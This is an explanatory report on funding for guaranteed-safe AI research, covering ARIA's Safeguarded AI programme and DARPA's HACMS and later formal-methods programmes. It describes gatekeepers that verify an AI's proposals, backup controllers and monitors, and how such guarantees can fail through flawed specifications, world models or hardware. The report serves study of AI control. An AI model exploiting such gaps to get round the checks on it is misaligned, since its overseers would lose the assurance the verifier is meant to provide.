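# Funding and talent for guaranteed-safe AI research compared with frontier AI development

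## What counts as guaranteed-safe AI research and what counts as spending

Guaranteed-safe AI is a branch of AI safety research that tries to give AI systems, or the things they produce, safety guarantees that a machine can check mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and grouped a family of approaches under one framework. A few public programmes, some philanthropic funders and lately some venture investors pay for the research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work on a far larger scale. How much larger depends on which research counts as guaranteed-safe AI and which kind of money is counted on each side.

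### The framework

Most AI safety work is empirical. Researchers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, test it on fixed sets of questions, and monitor it after release. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, objects that such tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a system may face and give no quantitative assurance about the rest. He wrote as head of the UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)'s £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which is based on the 2024 framework.

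The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system can affect. A specification states in a formal language what the system must or must not do there. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The AI can be as opaque as any other neural network, because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier has accepted the proof.

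In a hypothetical example, an AI controller decides when a battery that powers a hospital should also sell power to the grid. The battery holds 100 kilowatt-hours. According to the world model, the hospital draws between 1 and 2 kilowatt-hours a minute, and whenever the battery is not selling, the grid can recharge it faster than the hospital drains it. The specification requires the battery always to hold enough to run the hospital for 30 minutes, which is 60 kilowatt-hours at the highest draw. If the controller proposes to sell 30 kilowatt-hours over the next five minutes, the verifier calculates that the worst case leaves 100 − 30 − (5 × 2) = 60 kilowatt-hours and approves the plan. It would block a plan to sell 40, which could leave only 50.

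Dalrymple's sample requirements for a real grid take the same form: voltage must never drop below a set level, and the system must always keep a set number of minutes of backup power. PSAL's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a power-systems project at Oxford, starts from a practical need for such guarantees. Learning controllers could coordinate large numbers of small devices on the grid, but their lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting them.

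Real systems involve chance, so the guarantee is usually a bound on the probability of a violation. The verifier has to establish that P(violation) ≤ ε for every P in M(c), where c is the controller, M(c) is the set of probability distributions that the world model allows when c is in charge, and ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. The world model has to include everything that can happen, a property that Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls sound overapproximation, but it need not predict what will happen. In the battery example, an upper limit on the hospital's demand is enough, without a forecast.

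A learned controller that acts continuously is harder to verify, since nobody can read a neural network line by line. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of ARIA's programme, proposes using certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. AI searches for a certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down by giving a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, much as a ball loses height in a bowl.

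Such a guarantee doesn't cover conditions the model leaves out. Suppose a heatwave pushes the hospital's draw to 3 kilowatt-hours a minute. After the approved sale the battery holds 55 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 18 minutes, so the hospital is short of power even though the proof is mathematically correct. Dalrymple proposes monitoring the running system for any departure from the model, and Ammann adds a simple backup controller that takes over when one appears. In the example, it would stop selling power and recharge the battery. The specification can be wrong too. Here it sets no limit on the battery's temperature, so a plan that overheats the battery passes. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware.

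Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop that drafted the framework paper, thinks these gaps are most of the problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the framework only moves the difficulty, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Replying to Ammann's defence, he also doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful. For example, a model in which the hospital may draw any amount is sound but not useful, because no sale ever passes under it.

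Part of Ammann's answer is to concede that the approach has limited scope. She expects it to suit domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open to specify. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, had already granted that verifying fully general AI may be impossible. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates call the approach feasible for closed domains but urgent for general AI. He asks for a working demonstration, which seems like the right request. The limited scope also matters when comparing budgets. Equal sums would not buy equivalent things, because funding for guaranteed-safe AI pays largely for tools fitted to particular domains, while a frontier developer's money pays for general-purpose models.

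### Proofs that a machine checks

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing systems and proving things about them, and they are much older than the guaranteed-safe AI framework. Formal verification is the part in which someone proves that a system meets its specification and a machine checks the proof.

A tester might run a sorting program on a thousand lists and check the results. A verifier instead proves by induction that the program sorts all of the infinitely many possible lists. The proof shows that the program sorts the empty list, and that if it sorts every list of a given length, it also sorts every list one item longer. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, whose small core checks each step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out that this makes it safe to let an AI write the proof, because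 the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again.

The checker doesn't catch errors in the specification. If the sorting program only has to return items in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because nothing requires it to keep the items. The seL4 project, which maintains a verified operating-system kernel, warns users that a proof establishes what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant.

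### Three ways to draw the line

The narrowest count includes only work on the framework itself: world models, safety specifications written against them, and verifiers that connect the two. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) clearly belongs in this count because it proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a symbolic version of it alongside, which a verifier can work on.

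Each count contains the one before it. The middle count covers all work that combines AI and formal verification for safety or security, including both proofs that help confine an AI and AI that writes proofs about important software. The wide count covers all formal methods research, including decades of work on compilers and chips that had nothing to do with AI.

It helps to classify money by the funder's purpose. Category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, is a useful example. In a 2026 programme statement, Ammann bets that engineers could use it as a common language to combine differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model that do not normally mix. A grant for that purpose belongs in the narrow count even if the mathematician never touches an AI system, but an ordinary mathematics grant that produces the same theorem belongs in none of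 the counts. A sceptic could reasonably reply that a purpose is easy to state, and that abstract mathematics should count only once someone has built a world model with it. That rule would shrink the narrow count a good deal.

A verified operating-system kernel is easier to classify. The kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what each program can access. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of one such kernel matches its abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Later proofs for some processors extend to the binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* defends such lists of assumptions by arguing that they reduce what a person must trust from thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces. None of this involves AI or a model of the physical world, so it belongs in the wide count. If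 a funder pays to run untrusted AI inside the kernel, or to have AI extend the proofs, that new money belongs in the middle count.

Some people would treat a verified kernel as a foundation for guaranteed-safe AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports that reading, since it lists verified program synthesis and systems built from verified components, starting with the hardware, under a heading for "guaranteed safety by design". Ammann reads the term more narrowly, as one specific use of formal methods.

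The largest sums may depend on how one classifies AI systems that prove mathematical theorems. If the system works in a proof assistant, the research advances a tool of formal methods, so it belongs in the wide count. It also belongs in the middle count when someone directs it at software security or AI safety. *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an issue of the field's newsletter, warns that venture capital going into Lean companies does not lead to AI security by default. The same issue predicts that most of these companies will move from mathematics to verified software in 2026, though one had told the newsletter that it only wanted to solve mathematical problems. It is safer to add this money to the middle count only after the companies move, because adding it earlier would count work that nobody has yet done, though an investor could fairly include all of it now based on the prediction.

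A general AI safety grant, such as one for testing chatbots or studying the insides of neural networks, falls outside all three counts. Organisations with several projects are harder to count. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists ARIA, Atlas Computing and LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, among those active in the area. The list is a good guide to who is involved, but adding up the organisations' whole budgets would include a good deal of other work.

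People working in the field have themselves changed what they count as guaranteed-safe AI research. In late 2025 the newsletter dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its title and became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the framework paper but found it "very scifi" and saw more to gain from easier, less controversial work. The writer also disliked using the word "guarantee" for one imperfect layer of defence among several. ARIA (2025) described a plan to extend its tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification, so a single programme can now include both narrow-count and middle-count work.

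### Kinds of money

An announced budget is the total that a funder says it will spend over a programme's whole life, while an award is money committed to a named recipient. Some of a budget may not be awarded for years, or ever. ARIA cancelled the selection for one planned award before choosing anyone, and in May 2026 Ammann's programme statement still listed funds that the agency had yet to allocate. Awards also tend to cover several years, so neither figure gives the yearly outlay, which is the money spent in a given twelve months. Newly raised venture capital isn't outlay either, because the company has not yet spent it.

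Capital expenditure, meaning money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is the biggest source of confusion in measuring spending on frontier AI research. Companies pay for these assets early and use them for years, so accountants spread the cost over the assets' working life. Some of the computing serves customers, and only the rest is research compute, which is used for experiments and training models. Many developers rent their computing from a cloud company, so adding the cloud company's capital expenditure to the developer's rent counts the same chips twice.

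Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which cost the employer no cash when it grants them but are valuable to someone deciding where to work. Universities and public programmes can rarely offer anything similar. Counting only cash therefore understates what a company pays a researcher, while counting shares at their latest price may overstate it if the price later falls.

An invented example shows how much the definition of spending matters. A public programme announces £50 million over five years and spends £10 million of it this year. A company buys a £2,400 million data centre this year and expects to use it for four years, at £600 million a year. A quarter of the computing, worth £150 million a year, goes to research. The company's research staff cost another £100 million a year, £60 million in cash and £40 million in shares. Excluding electricity, its research costs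 £250 million a year.

| What someone compares | Company | Programme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of research on each side | £250 million | £10 million | 25 to 1 |
| Whole data centre plus research pay, against one year of the programme | £2,500 million | £10 million | 250 to 1 |
| One year of company research, against the whole announced budget | £250 million | £50 million | 5 to 1 |

Counting the data centre's full cost in a single year, including the customers' share, inflates the ratio tenfold. Comparing five years of public funding with one year of the company's spending shrinks it fivefold. Every figure in the table is accurate, and a writer could quote any of the three ratios in good faith.

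The first row treats both sides alike, but it depends on how a data centre's computing divides between research and customers, which is the hardest number to get from outside. Company accounts may well show what the data centre cost, but they are much less likely to show this split. If research took half of the computing in this example instead of a quarter, the ratio would rise from 25 to 40.

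## ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple, who led the framework paper, also designed the public programme closest to it. The programme belongs to ARIA, a research funder that the UK Parliament created by an Act of 2022 to pursue high-risk science and technology. The government's science department pays for the agency, but programme directors with science and engineering backgrounds choose what to fund. Each director builds a programme around a goal, usually with £10 million to £100 million according to ARIA's *Funding*, and can stop or redirect projects as results come in. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports 15 programmes and 86 staff. The agency spent £152.3 million of a permitted £183.9 million in the year to March 2026, and its active multi-year research agreements totalled £514.1 million.

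Safeguarded AI started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, £59 million is about £17 million a year. Actual spending must have started more slowly, because ARIA spent only £16.5 million on research across all its programmes in the year to March 2025. Most of the programme's spending therefore comes after that date.

### The original plan

ARIA first divided the programme into three technical areas: tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to help with modelling and proving, and applications in fields such as energy and transport. It gave a sum for each call for proposals, so the plan is fairly easy to reconstruct.

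ARIA began by funding theory. In spring 2024 it offered up to £3.5 million, for the first year only, and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The recipients were to define a mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, many of them in category theory. One at the University of Birmingham develops supermartingale certificates, which do for systems involving chance roughly what Lyapunov functions do for deterministic ones.

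A larger call offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software platform and its user interfaces. Projects would last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises research funding. The network also advertised a £3.4 million sociotechnical call, which ARIA used to fund six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy. They study questions that the mathematics does not settle, such as who should choose ε, the level of risk allowed under a specification.

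ARIA's August 2024 applications call offered £5.4 million for a first phase, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams as nine. Their job was to learn what users needed and to write the first models by hand. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. In a second phase, two to four teams would share another £8.4 million and build products that an operator could actually use. (Elsewhere in the same call ARIA gives this sum as £8.2 million.)

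Machine learning accounted for another £19 million, nearly all of it in one award. Together the calls come to £53.9 million, so the original plan fitted within the £59 million budget, with £5.1 million left for theory after its first year and for a second phase of sociotechnical work.

### The £18 million machine-learning award

ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million to spend over 2026 and 2027. The organisation would develop the AI for a "gatekeeper", ARIA's name for a system that checks another AI's proposals in the way the framework describes. ARIA wanted to disprove the common objection that training AI to provably meet a safety specification would cost too much to be competitive, even if someone could specify safety in the real world.

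ARIA's April 2025 call describes four jobs for the organisation. It would train AI to help experts turn scientific knowledge into world models that people could audit. It would also train AI to draw consistent conclusions from those models, using fast approximations where exact calculation would take too long, and to search for proofs that a plan was safe. The fourth job would be to train the controllers and their backups. The organisation would further train copies of an existing frontier model for these jobs, so it wouldn't need to build a new large model.

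ARIA thought the resulting AI could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so it set unusual conditions. The recipient had to be a UK non-profit with a board whose only mission was to make decisions about developing and releasing the technology in the interests of society at large. Companies and universities could not hold the award directly, though either could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. Applicants had to explain how they would make their non-profit status as hard as possible to undo, how they would decide whether to release a model, and how they would protect it from theft. They also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, a fifth of ARIA's grant.

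Few existing organisations fit that description, so ARIA set aside £1 million to help people design one. Up to five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, would have three and a half months to write a full proposal. They could discuss it with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. ARIA warned that it might still fund nobody. It also told applicants to forecast how much their own work would improve their results over two years, and how much general progress in AI would improve them anyway.

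As the 1 October 2025 deadline for ARIA's main call approached, Dalrymple thought a dedicated team would be much less valuable than before, because general AI progress would soon produce many of the capabilities it was meant to develop "by default". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, he says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no one, ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, asked why they didn't stop the selection at once. The chief executive agreed, and they ended it.

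By May 2026 Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and he had become a technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, Ammann confirms his reason and says that the £18 million went to the tools instead, to widen their scope and speed up their development. She also gives a political reason for the wider change of direction. ARIA had hoped that a successful demonstration would help build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Such an agreement had become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme would now try to make society more resilient to AI.

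A gatekeeper protects everyone only if people cannot reach the powerful AI behind it by another route. ARIA says on its programme page that frontier progress had falsified its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. It gave this as its reason for cancelling the £8.4 million second phase of applications, though first-phase teams could finish their projects.

### Two readings of the cancellation

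A sceptic could say that ARIA gave up because it was too small to compete with frontier developers. With an award of £9 million a year, plus whatever it raised elsewhere, a new non-profit would have had to hire leading machine-learning researchers, buy computing and protect its models from theft. Its specially trained copies would also have become outdated quickly as frontier developers released better general models. On this reading, ARIA's statement that the capabilities would arrive by default meant that richer organisations would develop them first.

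Dalrymple's account suggests instead that ARIA stopped paying for something it would soon get anyway. If next year's general models can write world models and find proofs, a specialised team is poor value even for a funder with £1.8 billion. ARIA also kept the £18 million in the programme, moving it to open-source tools that Dalrymple hopes frontier developers will use to train their models. A proof checker's feedback is hard for an AI to game, and models trained on it would be better at using ARIA's tools.

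The saving is a convincing explanation for some of the award's four jobs. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to make models better at mathematics and code, and those skills carry over to proof search. They have less reason to train power-grid controllers with certified backups, and Dalrymple said only that many of the capabilities would arrive. It is also hard to know whether a good team was available, since ARIA stopped before choosing one.

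ARIA had wanted the non-profit to keep dangerous capabilities secure and decide in the public interest who should have them. Such an institution would not have emerged on its own. The revised programme has no equivalent, and its tools are open source by default. The case for leaving the proof-writing AI to others looks sound, but ARIA seems to have given up something, mostly influence over how powerful AI reaches the public.

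### The revised programme

The tools now have to serve AI agents as well as people. Existing proof software is designed for people working with text files. Ammann wants a shared database in which many agents can work on the same world model or proof at once, each on its own copy. The database would accept certain changes only with a valid proof attached. Since the agents would do most of the proving, people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the money funds work on ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

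The programme has shifted its applications from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity. AI is making software vulnerabilities much easier to find, and Dalrymple argues that results come faster in information technology than in physical systems. His first suggestion was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. ARIA is following the example of HACMS, an earlier US defence programme created by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive.

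ARIA offered £20 million in its May 2026 cybersecurity call. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software components and prove their main security properties. A separate "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks. The red team then spends a week trying to break it, which can expose gaps in the specification. In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and picks its next target.

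Under the call, even a small formal-methods team may now spend heavily on computing. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people and to budget for up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average. A project running from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for eight cycles, so computing could cost £1.6 million, or roughly half of a typical award. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA encourages teams to use whatever AI they can get, so some of this money may well go to frontier developers.

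ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. These include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that confines AI agents. If each team is the expected size, the eight projects employ only 16 to 32 people in total.

The agency then reopened the call to more blue teams on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect listed the same funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with an opening date of 4 September 2026, a first deadline of 31 October and decisions on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in a given round.

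### Whether the parts fit within £59 million

The table compares the original calls with the sums that ARIA has published since the change of course.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Revised programme |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | £3.5 million | £3.5 million |
| Software platform | £14.2 million | £14.2 million |
| Sociotechnical work, first phase | £3.4 million | £3.4 million |
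| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | £5.4 million |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Cancelled |
| Machine learning, preparatory teams | £1.0 million | £1.0 million |
| Machine learning, main award | £18.0 million | Cancelled |
| Extra money for tools | None | £18.0 million |
| Cybersecurity projects | None | £22.0 million |
| **Total** | **£53.9 million** | **£67.5 million** |

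The revised parts add up to £8.5 million more than the programme's £59 million, before any further awards from the rolling call. Cancelling the second applications phase freed £8.4 million, and the original calls left £5.1 million unassigned, which together provide £13.5 million of the £22 million for cybersecurity. If the whole £18 million went to tools, the remaining £8.5 million for cybersecurity must have come from somewhere else.

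Neither the revised thesis nor the programme page explains the difference. The sums in the calls are mostly ceilings or plans, so ARIA may have awarded less than it offered, or ended some platform projects after their first year. It may also have added money without changing the headline figure, which is plausible because it doubled its investment in another programme, on computing hardware, in 2025–26. For comparisons with other funders, £59 million is the safer figure because ARIA still gives it as the total.

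ARIA's published records of individual awards and payments don't give a reliable figure for what Safeguarded AI spends in a year. ARIA publishes its larger contracts and grants every quarter, and those for Safeguarded AI vary widely in size. In August 2024 it gave one individual £51,560 for a year's research, and in July 2025 it gave Zeroth Research £994,424 for 15 months. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the agency more than doubled a grant to Topos Research UK, which runs one of the theory projects, to £1.07 million. That may be an early sign of the extra spending on tools. The same document also lists invoices, but it labels most research payments only "Research Project", so an outsider would have to guess which programme many of them belong to.

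### How much remains in the narrow count

All of the original plan belonged in the narrow count, because ARIA's purpose throughout was to build and test gatekeepers. The parts that survived total £27.5 million and cover theory, the platform, the sociotechnical work, the first applications and the preparatory machine-learning teams.

The £22 million for cybersecurity belongs in the middle count. It combines AI with formal verification, but the call is for verified software components, which can be built without modelling a power grid or a supply chain. ARIA made a similar distinction in 2024, when it left verified software out of its applications call. The agency's mission is to change what people think is possible, and it considered that AI researchers already thought verified software was possible and valuable. Less than two years later, ARIA made verified software its main application.

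One argument for counting it as narrow would also apply to seL4 and almost every other verified program, so accepting that argument would make the narrow count nearly as wide as formal methods itself. The argument is based on the 2024 call, where ARIA noted that verified software suits a simplified gatekeeper, in which the logic of the specification already contains the world model.

The extra £18 million for tools is harder to classify. Ammann still wants the tools to express limits on the probability of harm and to handle physical systems controlled by neural networks. That work belongs in the narrow count, but the tools must also serve software and hardware verification, which falls outside it. The narrow count therefore covers between £27.5 million and £45.5 million of the £67.5 million in published sums, or roughly 40% to 70%, depending on how much of the £18 million is included. Of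 the £40 million that ARIA has assigned to tools and cybersecurity since it changed course, at least £22 million, more than half, falls outside the narrow count.

The change also postpones the working demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. The cancelled second phase was meant to produce one by the end of 2027, with an operator in a field such as energy or transport using the system in practice. A verified component that withstands red-team attacks would be good evidence that AI can make formal verification cheaper, but weak evidence that anyone can write a sound and useful model of a power grid. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027, when an applications project would have only months to run.

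ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme is a borderline case for the middle count. It funds ways for AI agents to negotiate and work together securely on behalf of people who may not trust one another. It has its own director, Alex Obadia, but ARIA now groups it with Safeguarded AI under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The two budgets total £108.8 million, nearly double Safeguarded AI's alone.

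Most of that addition would be a mistake, because an agent can negotiate securely with cryptography and careful engineering, without anyone proving that its actions are safe. However, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* includes formal AI security among its research topics, and in the 2026 call the agency says it wants this research to move security from testing to provable guarantees. Grants for that purpose belong in the middle count. They could enter the narrow count if a project checked an agent's actions against an explicit model of the world. The research grants range from £100,000 to £3 million each and also cover other topics, so the programme's headline budget is a poor guide to how much it spends on formal guarantees.

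## DARPA's formal-methods programmes and other public money

HACMS, which ARIA is following in cybersecurity, was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA has funded formal methods for much longer than ARIA has, and HACMS ended long enough ago for its results to be clear. But few of DARPA's formal-methods programmes fit the guaranteed-safe AI framework, because most verify ordinary software or small learned components of a vehicle rather than general AI.

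### How DARPA pays for research

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers run programmes that each have a goal, an end date and several outside teams that compete for contracts. Urban (2016), in *DARPA S&T Program*, counted 98 managers on four-year appointments, about 250 programmes, 2,000 contracts and other agreements, and a budget of about $3 billion a year. That is an average of about eight contracts or other agreements and $12 million a year per programme.

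US defence budget documents normally give three yearly figures for a programme: the amount for the year just finished, an estimate for the current year, and a request for the next. Requests can differ greatly from the final amount, so adding them up can overstate spending. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) gives the 2016 request for HACMS as $34.5 million, but DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) gives $20.5 million for the same year.

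These lines are closer to yearly spending than ARIA's announced budget is, though contractors may spend the money later. The HACMS lines cover the whole programme.

| US financial year | HACMS budget line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $8.25 million | Final |
| 2013 | $16.06 million | Final |
| 2014 | $23.89 million | Final |
| 2015 | $24.00 million | Estimate |
| 2016 | $20.48 million | Final |
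| 2017 | $12.97 million | Estimate |
| **Total** | **$105.65 million** | |

In its peak years, HACMS cost about twice as much as the average DARPA programme, but it was less than 1% of the $2.779 billion listed for the agency for 2014 in DARPA's *President's Budget Request*. The HACMS figure excludes a related programme for finding hidden malicious functions in commercial devices, which DARPA had split off from HACMS and given its own budget line.

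HACMS cost an average of about $18 million a year over six years. Safeguarded AI averages £17 million a year, or roughly $23 million. US prices have risen by more than a third since HACMS was at its peak, so the two programmes have had similar yearly budgets in real terms. HACMS is therefore a useful guide to what ARIA's money might buy.

### What the HACMS teams built and the red team attacked

Kathleen Fisher presented DARPA's HACMS programme to possible bidders in February 2012 (*High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)*, 2012). Its premise was that formal methods could remove many of the software bugs that hackers use to take over vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the fullest account. All three helped run the programme, so they had an interest in its success, but they describe tests in which professional attackers had every advantage except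 physical access to the vehicle.

The teams worked on pairs of vehicles. For example, everyone could study an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. The ground vehicles included an American-built car.

The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles, with full access to their documents and source code. It found significant vulnerabilities in all four, as DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) confirms. While the quadcopter was in the air, the attackers made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

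HACMS then ran in three phases of 18 months, and the red team returned at the end of each one. In the first phase, the air team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out errors in how a program uses memory. Attackers often exploit such errors to run their own code. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the team proved three properties of it:

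- The software is memory-safe, so attacks that depend on memory errors fail.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

By the end of the phase, the quadcopter had lost a little of its original functionality, as only about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation worked. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

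The second phase addressed a more realistic problem, because rewriting all the software on a military aircraft is impractical. The team put a computer running the seL4 kernel on the quadcopter and divided its software into two partitions. One held the verified code that handled communications with the ground, while the other held Linux and a camera application, both unverified. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly.

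This time the red team started inside the system, with administrator rights in the Linux partition and the ability to run any code there. During one flight it launched a full attack and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In six weeks the attackers did not escape from the partition or disrupt either aircraft's flight. The helicopter had flown 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

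In the third phase, the teams added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. They proved that the helicopter's geofence met its specification, and seL4 protected the geofence from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

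The geofence is the part of HACMS that most resembles guaranteed-safe AI. It limits what an aircraft can do whatever the rest of the software does, much as a gatekeeper would limit an AI controller. But HACMS belongs in the wide count because the untrusted software was Linux and a camera program rather than an AI, and DARPA's purpose was to protect military vehicles from hackers.

### What HACMS did not prove

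The teams assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle before a test. The proofs also did not cover jamming. The third property applies only to messages that reach the quadcopter, so an attacker can still cut off the operator by blocking the radio signal.

No one proved that the complete aircraft was safe. The strongest proofs covered selected components, and the system-wide proofs covered a few security properties. The red team could attack anything within the rules, so its six weeks without a successful attack add evidence about what the proofs didn't cover. But this was a test, and a better team, or the same team with more time, might have succeeded.

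Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can undermine a proof. Their example is CompCert, a compiler whose author proved that the machine-level code it produces behaves as the original C program does. Researchers who tested compilers with random programs found 325 bugs across several of them, including some in CompCert. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The researchers found none in the verified middle section, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. Hatfield-Dodds expects errors like the one in the hardware model to trouble guaranteed-safe AI.

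DARPA decided to fund HACMS partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed, and the programme benefited from that work without paying for it. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and the team spent another nine improving its tools. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and needed 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 per line of code. Other verified systems took less effort (a small hypervisor needed about nine lines of proof per line of code), but most were research prototypes.

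Automatic solvers, which work out whether a long logical formula can be true, had also improved. Verification tools use them to check many steps without human help. In one comparison on the same computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

HACMS's $106 million produced a convincing demonstration in a field that already had a verified kernel (seL4), a verified compiler and fast solvers. ARIA's cybersecurity teams start from a similar position and have better AI. ARIA's original plan for power grids had no equivalent of seL4 to build on, so a budget the size of HACMS's would probably have achieved less there.

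### DARPA's later programmes

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which aimed to give engineers tools to design cyberattack resistance into vehicles from the start. The agency requested $17 million for it in 2018. CASE also belongs in the wide count.

Other DARPA programmes used formal methods for only part of their work. CRASH, which cost $28.5 million in 2013, included verified operating-system components, new processors and software that repairs itself. Including the full amount would inflate the wide count, but the share spent on proofs is hard to separate.

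The Assured Autonomy programme extended DARPA's formal-methods work to machine learning (DARPA, 2017). Safety standards for vehicles had generally assumed that a system stops changing once it enters service and that a human operator is there to help, but neither assumption holds for an autonomous vehicle that keeps learning. The programme's goal is "continual assurance", meaning evidence of safety that engineers establish at design time and update as the system runs and learns.

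Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes one team's approach, using the example of an underwater vehicle with learned components whose training data cannot cover every situation it will meet. The team applied formal verification to parts of the problem and built assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments can include proofs, but they can also rest on tests and expert judgement. Researchers across the programme produced a shared toolbox and set up a competition for neural-network verifiers, according to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*.

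Assured Autonomy as a whole belongs in the middle count, because its learned components were small and it also paid for testing and monitoring. There is a good argument for moving some of its projects into the narrow count, since proving that a learned controller keeps a vehicle safe requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the framework requires the same kind of model.

DARPA took a different approach in Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), launched in 2022, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. Such rules are easier to verify than learned weights. ANSR belongs in the middle count for the same reason as Assured Autonomy.

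In March 2023, DARPA announced PROVERS, a programme that returned to ordinary software (DARPA, 2023). The announcement describes tools that would guide software engineers towards designs that are easier to prove correct, so that verification depends less on scarce specialists. The tools should also reduce the work of repairing proofs. A small change to a program can invalidate a proof that took months to write, which makes verification a poor fit for software that changes every week.

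BAE Systems' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024) reports a $6 million contract for one part of PROVERS. One contract is not enough to estimate the programme's total funding. HACMS funding can't fill the gap either, because programmes in the same part of DARPA's 2016 budget ranged from $4.5 million to $22.6 million. PROVERS belongs in the wide count because of its stated purpose, and any of its projects that train AI to write or repair proofs about important software belong in the middle count.

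DARPA's newer Exponentiating Mathematics programme, launched in 2025, combines AI and formal proof more directly. It aims to speed up pure mathematics with AI that can break a problem into smaller results and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and a formal language. It belongs in the wide count, like the work of the Lean companies that have yet to move from mathematics into software.

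### Getting the results into use

DARPA's job is largely done once it has shown that something is possible, and others then have to adopt it. Adoption of its formal-methods research has been slow. Nearly a decade after HACMS, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving that research into military production.

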